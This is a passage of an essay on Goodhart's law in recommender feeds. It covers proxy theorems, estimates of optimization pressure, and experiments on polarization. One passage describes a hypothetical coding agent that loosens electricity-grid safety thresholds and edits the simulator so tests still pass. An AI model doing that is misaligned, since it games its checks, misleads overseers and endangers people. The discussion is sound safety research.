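Overall utility rises until the proxy reaches 10, then falls back to its starting level by the time the proxy reaches 14. Only about the last 1% of the proxy's rise leaves people worse off than they were at the start. Anyone who stopped optimizing well before the maximum would correctly conclude that the recommender had done some good.

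Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that every proxy that omits an attribute ends in a loss if three conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to something impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute adds to utility independently and brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses as it grows. Second, the optimizer must drive its proxy all the way to the limit. Third, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The loss can then be as large as the lowest possible value of that attribute allows.

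They also give conditions under which small steps are safe. For each attribute, they compare the utility gained from a small increase with the resources it uses. If the proxy consists of the attributes that yield the most utility per unit of resources, and the optimizer wastes nothing, a small enough rise in the proxy raises utility. In the table's first row, revenue and quality yield seven times as much utility per unit of resources as diversity and well-being.

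By the third row the comparison has reversed, and any further optimization immediately does harm. So slightly more optimization could make an established feed worse, even though optimizing the same proxy improved it at first. A small loss at low pressure might mean that the proxy was always bad, or that the feed had already passed its best point when measurement began. If V includes the health of a country's politics, low polarization could be one of the omitted attributes.

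### A reader who changes

A feed can also alter the tastes it is meant to satisfy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate this by representing a user's original taste as the number 0.2 and each recommended item as another number. The user's current taste is an average of 0.2 and everything the recommender has shown so far, with the original taste counting as α items. After 100 items, the original taste has a third of the weight if α is 50 but less than 5% if α is 5, in which case the user's current taste mostly reflects what they have been shown.

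After each item, the user says whether they would have preferred a higher or a lower number. The recommender then moves in that direction by ω divided by the number of rounds so far, so ω controls how fast it adapts. Items closer to the user's current taste give more satisfaction, which accumulates over 100 rounds.

The developers in this story choose ω by testing it on a model of the user with α = 50, but the real user has α = 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω and found a correlation of 0.8 between the modeled user's satisfaction and the real user's. The value that gave the modeled user the most satisfaction, 61,099, gave the real user only 986. The best value for the real user would have given them 56,539.

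El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that such a simple example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice, and offer it only as a reason not to rule out dangerous overoptimization. The comparison is with the best algorithm rather than a random one, so it shows a very large forgone value but doesn't establish a loss. The satisfaction formula also gives 100,000 points for a single perfect match, more than either algorithm earned in all 100 rounds, so a few lucky near-matches may account for much of the gap. The formula also gives full credit for satisfying a taste that the recommender created, which is questionable if V is what the user would want on reflection.

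The mechanism is still plausible. It would cause little change while the user has seen only a few items and possibly a great deal later, so the length of exposure matters as well as the number of posts searched. Tests on recorded data would not detect it, because the people in the records cannot react to the new algorithm.

### Agents that do more than choose from a list

Feeds mostly select from existing posts, but some optimizers can make plans and act on them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could reduce them by loosening the safety thresholds, and then edit the simulator so that the tests still passed. The danger comes from the agent's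 competence, because an agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do this.

Their main theorem, published in March, concerns an agent that knows its environment and fully optimizes a fixed proxy. For the agent's average performance to stay above a chosen safety threshold, the proxy has to contain at least this much information about what people want:

information ≥ (1 / highest attainability) × D

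The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold rises above the value people would get from an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal. (Strictly, the theorem adds half a standard deviation to the value from the arbitrary goal.) If the threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary goal yields 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If, in addition, no outcome has an attainability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

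Half a gigabyte of information about preferences is a lot, but it could be obtained. The theorem is alarming only if the real quantities are more extreme, and Marklund and colleagues think they are. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of safe outcomes to fall back on.

The theorem also requires two kinds of independence. First, how good the outcomes are must be unrelated to what the agent can attain. Second, the rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether a nearly identical one is. Recommenders work largely because posts don't meet the second condition, since someone who likes one post will probably like similar ones.

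Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with perfect generalization inside each group and none between groups. The bound then depends on how attainable whole groups are. Groups could be much more attainable than single outcomes, which would make the requirement much smaller. Marklund and colleagues argue that groups need not be much more attainable, but they assume a deterministic environment in which all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. The theorem is better read as identifying conditions for catastrophe than as showing that real systems meet them.

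At lower pressure the same model gives a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. The starting level is the best an agent could do without any information about the environment or people's preferences. The agent then optimizes a proxy, with a penalty for moving away from this uninformed behaviour. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of optimization will beat the starting level, as long as some of the policies that look equally good without information might turn out better than others. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a particular proxy, such as predicted engagement, is suitable. By the covariance rule, gentle optimization helps if the proxy is positively correlated with the goal.

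In November, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers proposed a scale for how bad an outcome is. The scale starts from the baseline value, which is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance is suboptimal if it falls short of the best possible, even if it beats the baseline, and detrimental if it is below the baseline. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but not catastrophic. To measure severity, the researchers add an orthogonal value, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world in which every state is random. Performance is η-catastrophic if it falls below the baseline by at least a share η of the distance from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

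In their small grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8, the orthogonal value is 0 and no agent can score more than 10. An agent that scores 9 is suboptimal but useful. One that scores 7 is detrimental and has undone about a tenth of what people had, and one that scores 0.8 has undone about nine tenths. The definition in an early version of the March paper used the value that a highly competent agent would produce while pursuing an unrelated goal. Marklund and colleagues now call that definition problematic because it depends on non-obvious facts about what such an agent would achieve.

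An optimizer's performance is suboptimal when some value is forgone, and detrimental when the result is worse than having no optimizer at all. For a feed, having no optimizer means a world without the recommender, not a random ordering of the same posts. Even a clear loss from a feed could be very far from a catastrophe.

### Predictions at low and high pressure

Most of these mechanisms predict a gain at low optimization pressure, so a feed that helps its users may still be subject to any of them. A loss at low pressure is more informative because it suggests that the proxy is negatively related to the goal at the feed's starting point. The table gives changes in the goal relative to no optimization.

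| Mechanism | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise | Small gain | Larger gain, with a larger shortfall |
| Covariance of V and X below −Var(V), bell curves | Small loss | Large loss |
| Heavy-tailed independent error | Gain | Gain shrinks towards zero, but no loss |
| Heavy-tailed error concentrated on bad options | Gain, unless the covariance is strongly negative | Loss, possibly without limit |
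| Limited set of possible options | Gain | Gain disappears; loss if the highest-scoring options are bad |
| Omitted attributes | Gain if the proxy covers what people most need more of; otherwise often a loss | Loss if an omitted attribute can fall far enough |
| Habit-forming feedback | Little change at first | Possibly a large loss as exposure accumulates |
| Capable agent with a fixed proxy | Gain if the proxy is suitable | Catastrophic loss if the proxy contains too little information and the theorem's conditions hold |

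## Estimating how hard a recommender optimizes

The defence of Goodhart's law depends on recommenders being weak optimizers. We can test that roughly by measuring how many posts a feed searches, how many it shows and how well it predicts engagement.

### Counting in nats

KL divergence compares how often each option appears with and without optimization. If a feed shows a post k times as often as an unoptimized process would, that post contributes ln k, and the KL divergence is the average contribution over the posts the feed shows. Suppose a feed picks at random from the 1% of posts with the highest scores. Each of those posts is 100 times as likely to appear, so the KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

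The formula for best-of-n, which Gao and colleagues use in their experiments, is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let q be the share of all posts that score lower than a given post. A random post is equally likely to have any q between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n random posts, q has density n × q^(n−1), because the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of that density's logarithm, ln n + (n − 1) ln q, for the winning post. The average of ln q is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000, so searching a thousand times as many posts only about doubles the KL divergence.

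In the blogger's account of X's August code, the system gathers a few thousand candidates and shows 35. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), estimates that platforms in general use a fast first step to reduce everything on the platform to a few hundred candidates. He also cites Instagram's statement that in 2016, before it ranked posts, people saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. The table converts these figures to nats, taking "a few thousand" as 3,000 and "a few hundred" as 300. The last column gives the average gain in the score, in standard deviations, if scores follow a bell curve.

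| Selection | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of posts from followed accounts | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top 35 of 300 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Top 35 of 3,000 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Best of 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 |

The last row shows the largest search that Gao and colleagues ran on a language model. They derived their formulas from searches of up to 1,000. By this count, X's ranking is not much weaker than a typical laboratory search, but ranking Instagram's 2016 feed would have been much milder.

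The count also depends on what we treat as unoptimized. In notes on its ranking model, X (2026) describes a first stage that searches millions of posts. If that stage kept 3,000 out of 3 million and chose them purely for expected engagement, it would add another 6.9 nats. But the stage matches posts to the person's history. Few people would want a feed drawn at random from all of X, and much of what the stage does must be as harmless as finding posts in a language the person reads.

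### Why nats do not compare across methods

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods of optimization. They optimized language models against the same kind of proxy in two ways, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence for a similar gain in the proxy. Best-of-n stays close to what the model would have written without optimization, and its KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model as altered by earlier steps, and KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

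They also point out that a system can change a lot without optimizing for the proxy at all. A feed that showed only posts from accounts whose names begin with Q might have a KL divergence of 4 or 5 nats and exert no pressure on engagement. Conversely, a small change in the right place can have a large effect on behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

So 4.5 nats in a feed and 4.5 nats of reinforcement learning are not the same amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that measuring pressure by the gain in the proxy score made the two methods look more alike. For feeds, that suggests relying more on the last column of the table, although a standard deviation among X's posts is not equivalent to one among a chatbot's answers.

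### What makes the effective pressure lower

A feed optimizes predicted engagement, and the predictions are poor for any one person and post. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Ranking can still be effective at these rates. If a person would have engaged with one random post in 5,000, a rate of 1% is a fiftyfold improvement. Narayanan thinks recommenders are imprecise about individuals but accurate in the aggregate.

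He also describes a 2016 attempt to predict how often people would retweet a tweet. The best model explained at most half of the variance, so the correlation between its predictions and the outcomes was at most 0.71. If X's score had a correlation of 0.71 with how engaging each post really is to the viewer, the gain of 2.6 standard deviations in the score would become a gain of 1.8 in real engagement. A perfect predictor could achieve the same gain by picking the best of about 20 posts. If the correlation were 0.5, a perfect predictor could match the resulting gain by picking the best of six or seven.

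These estimates are loose because the retweet study concerned a tweet's whole audience, while X's current model has much more information about each user. Still, the effective search is probably much smaller than the number of candidates suggests, though not small enough to make the shortfall negligible.

The supply of posts is another limit. A feed that only selects posts cannot show anything more engaging than the best one already written. X's filters narrow the supply further by dropping posts more than 48 hours old, as Antipov reports, and posts the person has already seen. Somebody who keeps scrolling therefore moves down the ranking. If the system finds 3,000 candidates for a person in a day and they look at 300, they see the top 10%, which is 2.3 nats, compared with 4.5 for the first 35 posts.

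A recommender has the least to choose from when it is limited to posts from followed accounts, as in the Instagram case. That limit has been loosening. Narayanan describes a shift from feeds built on subscriptions and resharing to feeds that can recommend anything. He says Facebook and Instagram have been moving that way under pressure from TikTok.

Most ranking formulas also have a very short horizon. They predict what a person will do on seeing one post, not how the post will change their habits. According to X's notes on its May 2026 release, the model scores each candidate without information about the others. It therefore cannot pick a dull post to make the next one more gripping, or plan a month of posts to cultivate a taste for arguments. A post can still have such an effect, but the model does not optimize for it.

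Platforms find it hard to optimize over a longer horizon because long-term effects are slow to measure. According to Narayanan, a company can easily test a change on a random group of users and see whether they open the app the next day, but six months is too long to wait for most decisions. Facebook did run some long tests. In one, sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

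### Corrections by staff

People at the company also intervene by making the feed follow its score less closely, which lowers the optimization pressure, or by changing the score, which directs the same pressure at a different target.

X does the first when it spreads out similar posts, which lowers the total score by some amount. It also lifts some new posts by little-known authors to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Antipov reports that in August the published settings limited this boost to authors with up to 1,000 followers. By December, according to Mick, it covered accounts with under 50,000, though only for viewers who read the post's language. In its May notes, X had said it removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That may be true of the model that predicts engagement, but the published system still has many hand-made rules around that model.

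Changing the weights is an example of the second. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees typically set them by hand, using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, show that the company's 2018 formula gave resharing a post 30 times the weight of liking it. Facebook realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The weight on comments stayed high, and Narayanan thinks the fix may have backfired too, since divisive posts reliably get comments.

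Milli, Pierson and Garg used a simple model to work out how much weight a platform should give each user action to serve users best. An action should count for more if people mostly take it on posts they value, and for less if the platform predicts it poorly. They applied this method to about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The resulting weights gave users more value than weights that ignored prediction error, and they also reduced misinformation, though they weren't designed to. A platform can therefore reduce some harms without optimizing any less hard.

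Companies do not always accept lower engagement in exchange for such corrections, though. In early 2021, Facebook surveyed users and trained a model to recognize posts that were "bad for the world". Demoting those posts worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. Corrections can only partly restrain optimization for engagement if companies reject or weaken the ones that reduce it.

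Regular retraining on a constant supply of new data is a further correction. Gao and colleagues calculate that periodically retraining a proxy on fresh human judgements should reduce overoptimization, but not the part of the gap that comes from noise. Retraining helps a feed less, because its fresh data are mostly clicks, replies and viewing times. These data can correct a wrong prediction that a person will reply, but they don't show whether a person who replied regretted it, unless the person also presses something like "not interested".

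### What makes the effective pressure higher

The recommender selects posts again every time somebody opens the app. KL divergences add up over independent choices, so a person who sees 100 posts a day at 4.5 nats each has received about 164,000 nats after a year. This total reflects accumulated exposure, and the posts at the end of the year need be no more extreme than those on the first day. Accumulated exposure matters mainly for mechanisms that change the reader.

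Repetition also improves the predictions. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of over half a million reactions. If such a record raised the correlation between predicted and real engagement from 0.5 to 0.71, the effect would be the same as going from the best of six or seven posts to the best of about 20, without the platform having to search any more candidates.

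A large platform can optimize more than the order of posts. Its staff test new weights, layouts and features on random groups of users and tend to keep whatever brings people back. An experiment with a hundred times as many users can detect effects a tenth of the size, so a company with hundreds of millions of users can find many tiny improvements in engagement that a small company would miss. This search is slow, but it covers features such as autoplay and notifications, where causal Goodhart is a risk.

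Other users also do some of the searching when they retweet. Narayanan cites a finding that fewer than one tweet in 100,000 gets 1,000 retweets. A feed containing only such tweets would differ from a random draw by at least 11.5 nats. But luck decides much of what goes viral, so a large part of that difference would not be pressure towards any particular kind of post.

The last source of pressure is the people who write the posts. Milli, Pierson and Garg model the predicted chance of each action as a sum:

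prediction = value + bias + noise + producer's effort

Bias is the user's tendency to take that action for reasons other than value, and effort is whatever the producer does to attract the action without making the post better. In the model, two producers compete for the top place, and each puts effort into an action in proportion to the action's weight divided by how hard it is to manipulate. Both make the same effort, so the ranking is what it would have been without it. Only the producers lose, because their effort gains them nothing.

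That result depends on treating the value of a post as fixed, which ignores the harm that baiting people for replies probably does to readers. The same paper quotes a leaked Facebook document in which European political parties complained that the 2018 change had forced them to be more negative. Narayanan cites research showing that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention, and a former Fox News social media producer who said they deliberately posted divisive content to get comments.

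Adaptation of this kind changes the pool of candidates, so a KL divergence measured against that pool does not capture it. Suppose every author on a platform starts writing slightly angrier posts because angry posts do better. A random draw from the platform is then angrier too, and the ranked feed can look no worse by comparison. An experiment that changes the feed for a few thousand people also misses this adaptation, because authors keep writing for everyone else.

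### From choosing posts to generating them

Some of these limits have weakened since 2025. X's ranking model is now a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model from xAI. It only scores existing posts and doesn't write new ones, so the switch mainly affects how good its predictions are.

Generative recommenders can optimize harder than systems that score a shortlist. They produce the identifiers of the items to show, one after another, much as a language model produces words. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou introduced one, OneRec, in 2025. Such a model can choose from beyond the few thousand candidates that a cruder method would have shortlisted, and it can compose a session as a whole. Its developers can also train it directly against a model of what users will respond to, which makes it more like the reinforcement learning in Gao and colleagues' experiments than like best-of-n.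 But it still selects from existing videos and doesn't make new ones.

Feeds of AI-generated content relax that limit too. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated short videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing them. In both, people asked for the videos and a recommender chose which ones others saw, so the recommender still did not create its own options. The immediate change was that videos became easier to make. A creator who makes 1,000 versions of a clip instead of ten, and publishes the most promising, roughly doubles the expected maximum before the platform ranks anything.

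Platforms may resist some of this. According to Mick's account of X's code, X labels AI-written replies "llm slop" and restricts them for 30 days. A platform that generated its own posts would have less reason to restrict AI-written content. If it also steered the generator by predicted engagement, the feed could come to include kinds of posts that nobody had written before, and the model would have no data on how people react to them. One would expect extremal Goodhart in that case, and evidence from feeds that rank human posts would be a poor guide to it. It is unclear how far any large platform has gone in this direction.

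### Pressure and leverage

A feed like X's probably selects posts whose predicted engagement is two or three standard deviations above the average candidate's, and whose real engagement is perhaps one or two above. This is moderate optimization pressure, applied many times a day to a very large number of people.

This pressure is still on engagement, and how much another outcome moves depends on leverage, the change in that outcome per unit of pressure on engagement. In the earlier example of hostility between parties, leverage was the correlation r between hostility and the score, multiplied by the response of people's attitudes to hostile posts. A small effect can come from low pressure or low leverage, and we can't tell which from its size.

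The feed in that example picked the best of 1,000 posts with r at 0.1, and made people 0.65 degrees colder towards the other party. A much weaker optimizer that picks the best of only four posts, with r at 0.3 and the same response, makes them 0.62 degrees colder. If both picked from a million posts, the first would make people 0.97 degrees colder and the second 2.9 degrees. Someone who attributes the original result to weak optimization would be right to worry about a stronger optimizer if the feed was like the second, but much less so if it was like the first.

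Researchers can separate low pressure from low leverage by measuring engagement alongside the outcome. If switching the ranking on barely changes how much people click and scroll, the pressure is probably low. If engagement rises a lot and attitudes hardly move, the leverage is low. Nature Asia (2026) summarizes an experiment that recorded both. In 2023, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya of the Paris School of Economics and colleagues assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people towards more conservative policy priorities and towards following conservative activists. Taking people off the algorithm had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. The algorithm therefore had some leverage over political attitudes, and how much depended on whether the researchers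 switched it on or off.

Each outcome also needs its own estimate of leverage. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports an August study that found X's ranking wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. If that is right, the same pressure could have more leverage over whether people enjoyed the past hour than over their politics.

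## Reading the feed experiments

A feed can optimize fairly hard and still move political attitudes by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, so a null result is hard to interpret without knowing how small an effect the experiment could have detected. That depends on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. The "smallest detectable effects" below apply this rule to published standard errors, intervals and p-values.

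Most of the experiments measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th to the 51st percentile.

### Switching the ranking off

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023, *Science*) reported one that ran for three months with more than 20,000 people on each platform. The researchers gave a random subset a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked feed. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Three related experiments removed reshared posts, demoted posts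 from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of all four as "robust null effects".

If 20,000 people are split evenly between two feeds and surveyed once at the end, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.04 standard deviations. Surveying people beforehand too makes an experiment more sensitive, and an uneven split makes it less sensitive, but the limit in this study was probably roughly that size. Polarization and political attitudes are side effects. The drop in use confirms that ranking raised engagement, but it doesn't show whether ranking had given people better posts.

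Meta also changed the ranked feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency changes after the election to limit misinformation, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using separate data from Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period starting on November 3. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, so more than half of it fell within that period.

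The criticism applies most directly to Guess and colleagues' finding that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of this difference, but the changes probably can't explain all of it. Even if they caused the entire 24% drop and applied throughout the study, the ranked feed's share without them would have been about 78% (59.1% / 0.76) of the chronological feed's, which is still 22% lower. This check is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

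For polarization, the worry is that the ranked feed was milder than usual, so the two feeds differed less than they would in an ordinary month. Bagchi and colleagues did not test this. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. This caveat is a fair defence of their general conclusion, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking changed during the experiment. The timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public, so outsiders cannot correct for them.

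Researchers can avoid this dependence on a company by controlling the ranking themselves. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, propose using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and run their own feeds. Researchers would then know exactly how the ranking worked in each group, although the results might not carry over to Facebook.

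### Switching the ranking on

Removing a ranked feed from people who have used one for years is different from introducing it to people who haven't been using one. The seven-week experiment on X mentioned earlier tested both. Of its 4,965 participants, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one before random assignment (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

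Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those assigned to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

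Switching the ranking off did not reverse this. The attitude index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A small sample cannot explain the difference, because this part of the experiment was three times larger and could have detected an effect of about 0.06, half the effect of switching the ranking on.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Someone who turns the ranking off keeps following the same accounts, so they may keep seeing the content that influenced them.

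This explanation is plausible, but the participants had chosen their original feeds. Using the chronological feed took an active choice, and the people who made it may respond differently to political posts. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, but they could not match on unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. The estimated effect of switching on is also about the smallest that could be reliably detected in this smaller group, so the true effect could be well below 0.12.

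The researchers found no significant effect on affective polarization. Their main measure combined it with party identity, which rarely changes in seven weeks, so the measure might miss a small change in feelings.

The conservative shift in opinion is a side effect too. The experiment shows that the ranking caused it, but not whether it left users or the country better or worse off. A question about life satisfaction comes closer to measuring the goal. Switching the ranking on lowered satisfaction by an estimated 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from a gain of about 0.04 to a loss of 0.10, which is compatible with either a small benefit or a modest harm.

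### Changing what the feed ranks for

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes several things at once. On X in 2023, posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, and posts from news organizations appeared less than half as often. The ranked feed also included posts from accounts the person did not follow. If opinions change after a switch, it is hard to know which of these differences was responsible, and if they don't, the effects of two differences may have cancelled out. A chronological feed is also not a neutral baseline, since it favours whoever posts most often.

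An experiment is easier to interpret if it still ranks the feed but changes what the ranking favors. The posts still come largely from those the platform selected, and the researchers know what kind of post they promoted or demoted. In the earlier model, a feed's effect on attitudes depended on how strongly it selected hostile posts and on how people responded to them. In a re-ranking experiment, researchers set the strength of selection directly, so they can measure how people respond.

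Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran such an experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which later appeared in *Science*, describes how 1,256 people installed a browser extension that altered their feeds for ten days. A language model flagged posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic acts, such as political violence. The extension showed some people fewer of these posts and others more. Participants knew their feeds would change, but not in which direction.

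People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree feeling thermometer, and people who saw more felt colder. An effect of 2.1 degrees is significant at the 5% level only if its standard error is below about 1.1 degrees, so the smallest detectable effect was at most 3 degrees. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect would have grown or faded.

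The Decoder, a news site, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, so hostility does seem to raise engagement. It also reports that greater exposure to hostile posts was associated with more anger and sadness. Those emotions bear more directly than polarization on the goal that engagement is a proxy for, although some people may think politics is worth getting angry about.

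The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and lasted longer. Stray and colleagues tested five rankings, three of them chosen through a competition, on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Their browser extension intercepted the posts each platform was about to show, usually the first 50 or so, and altered the selection within half a second. Each of the 9,386 participants saw either one of the five rankings or the platforms' usual ones throughout.

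The table gives the effects on affective polarization and on an index of users' experiences, in standard deviations with 95% intervals. A lower experience score is worse.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarization | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 (−0.062 to 0.012) |
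| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and moves down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 (−0.053 to 0.021) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 (−0.097 to −0.031) |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on politics and social issues with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 (−0.045 to 0.025) |
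| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 (−0.103 to −0.033) |
| All five together | | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 (−0.062 to −0.014) |

All five estimates for polarization are negative, which is encouraging, but the combined result is fragile. The researchers registered ten primary outcomes in advance, including well-being, empathy, political knowledge and support for political violence. Only polarization, user experience and time on the platforms changed significantly. The p-value for polarization is about 0.02, and a strict correction for testing ten outcomes would require one below 0.005.

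The experiment was also less sensitive than the researchers intended. They hoped for up to about 12,000 responses to the final survey but received 3,739. The smallest detectable effect was about 0.034 standard deviations for the five rankings together, slightly more than the effect they found, and around 0.05 for a single ranking.

The five estimates differ by about as much as chance alone would produce if every ranking had the same true effect, so the significant results for two rankings don't show that those two are the best. Picking out the two largest estimates would probably exaggerate those rankings' effects, just as the top-scoring post in a feed tends to be overrated.

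Stray and colleagues also report the combined result in degrees. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party averaged about 40 degrees, and the new rankings reduced it by 1.5. The researchers compare this with a rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades, so the reduction would undo two and a half years of polarization. But the reduction is only 0.04 standard deviations, and its interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so by itself it is not significant at the 5% level.

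The extension worked only in a desktop browser, not on phones, and participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day in that browser on the three platforms combined. The project lasted six months, but participants had used the new rankings for only three to four months when they answered the final survey. A platform that changed everyone's feed on every device might therefore see a larger effect, as Stray and colleagues expect.

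The experience index is this experiment's closest measure of the goal. It is based on questions such as whether, in the previous two weeks, people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them negatively. The new rankings scored slightly worse on it than the platforms' own, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts people did not follow. Well-being did not change detectably. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that engagement ranking causes a loss compared with these alternatives, though it does not compare engagement ranking with an unranked feed.

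The new rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but surprisingly increased it on X by 0.32 minutes, from an average of about three. Likes, comments and other interactions on X rose as well, though one of the five rankings, Diverse Approval, reduced both time and interactions there. If X's ranking had been close to maximizing either measure, replacing it with rankings designed for other purposes should have reduced that measure. X might still have been maximizing its own weighted score, which differs from the total number of interactions.

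### Comparing the estimates

The next table compares the polarization results. A negative number means less polarization. The figures from Gauthier and colleagues come from the index that includes party identity, and the figure in degrees is a thermometer rating of the other party.

| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on polarization | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | None detected | About 0.04 SD |
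| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | −0.004 SD (−0.04 to 0.03) | About 0.05 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | 0.002 SD (−0.02 to 0.03) | About 0.04 SD |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 10 days | −2.1 degrees | At most 3 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Five prosocial rankings | 3 to 4 months | −0.027 SD (−0.05 to −0.003) | About 0.03 SD |

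The null and positive results are compatible, because the experiments that switched ranking on or off could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found. Those experiments do make it unlikely that changing one person's feed for a few weeks or months has a large effect on affective polarization, say a fifth of a standard deviation.

The hypothetical feed described earlier made people 0.65 degrees colder towards the other party. An experiment as sensitive as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting an effect that small on its feeling thermometer.

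None of these studies measures how far the gain to users falls short of the gain in engagement, because none puts the two on the same scale. Experiments on people's attitudes could reveal a loss if they measured the right outcome, and the questions about life satisfaction and user experience are a start.

### What feeds show and what people want

Audits compare the posts that two feeds show the same person. They can show what a ranking favours, which the re-ranking experiments don't establish, but not how the posts change people.

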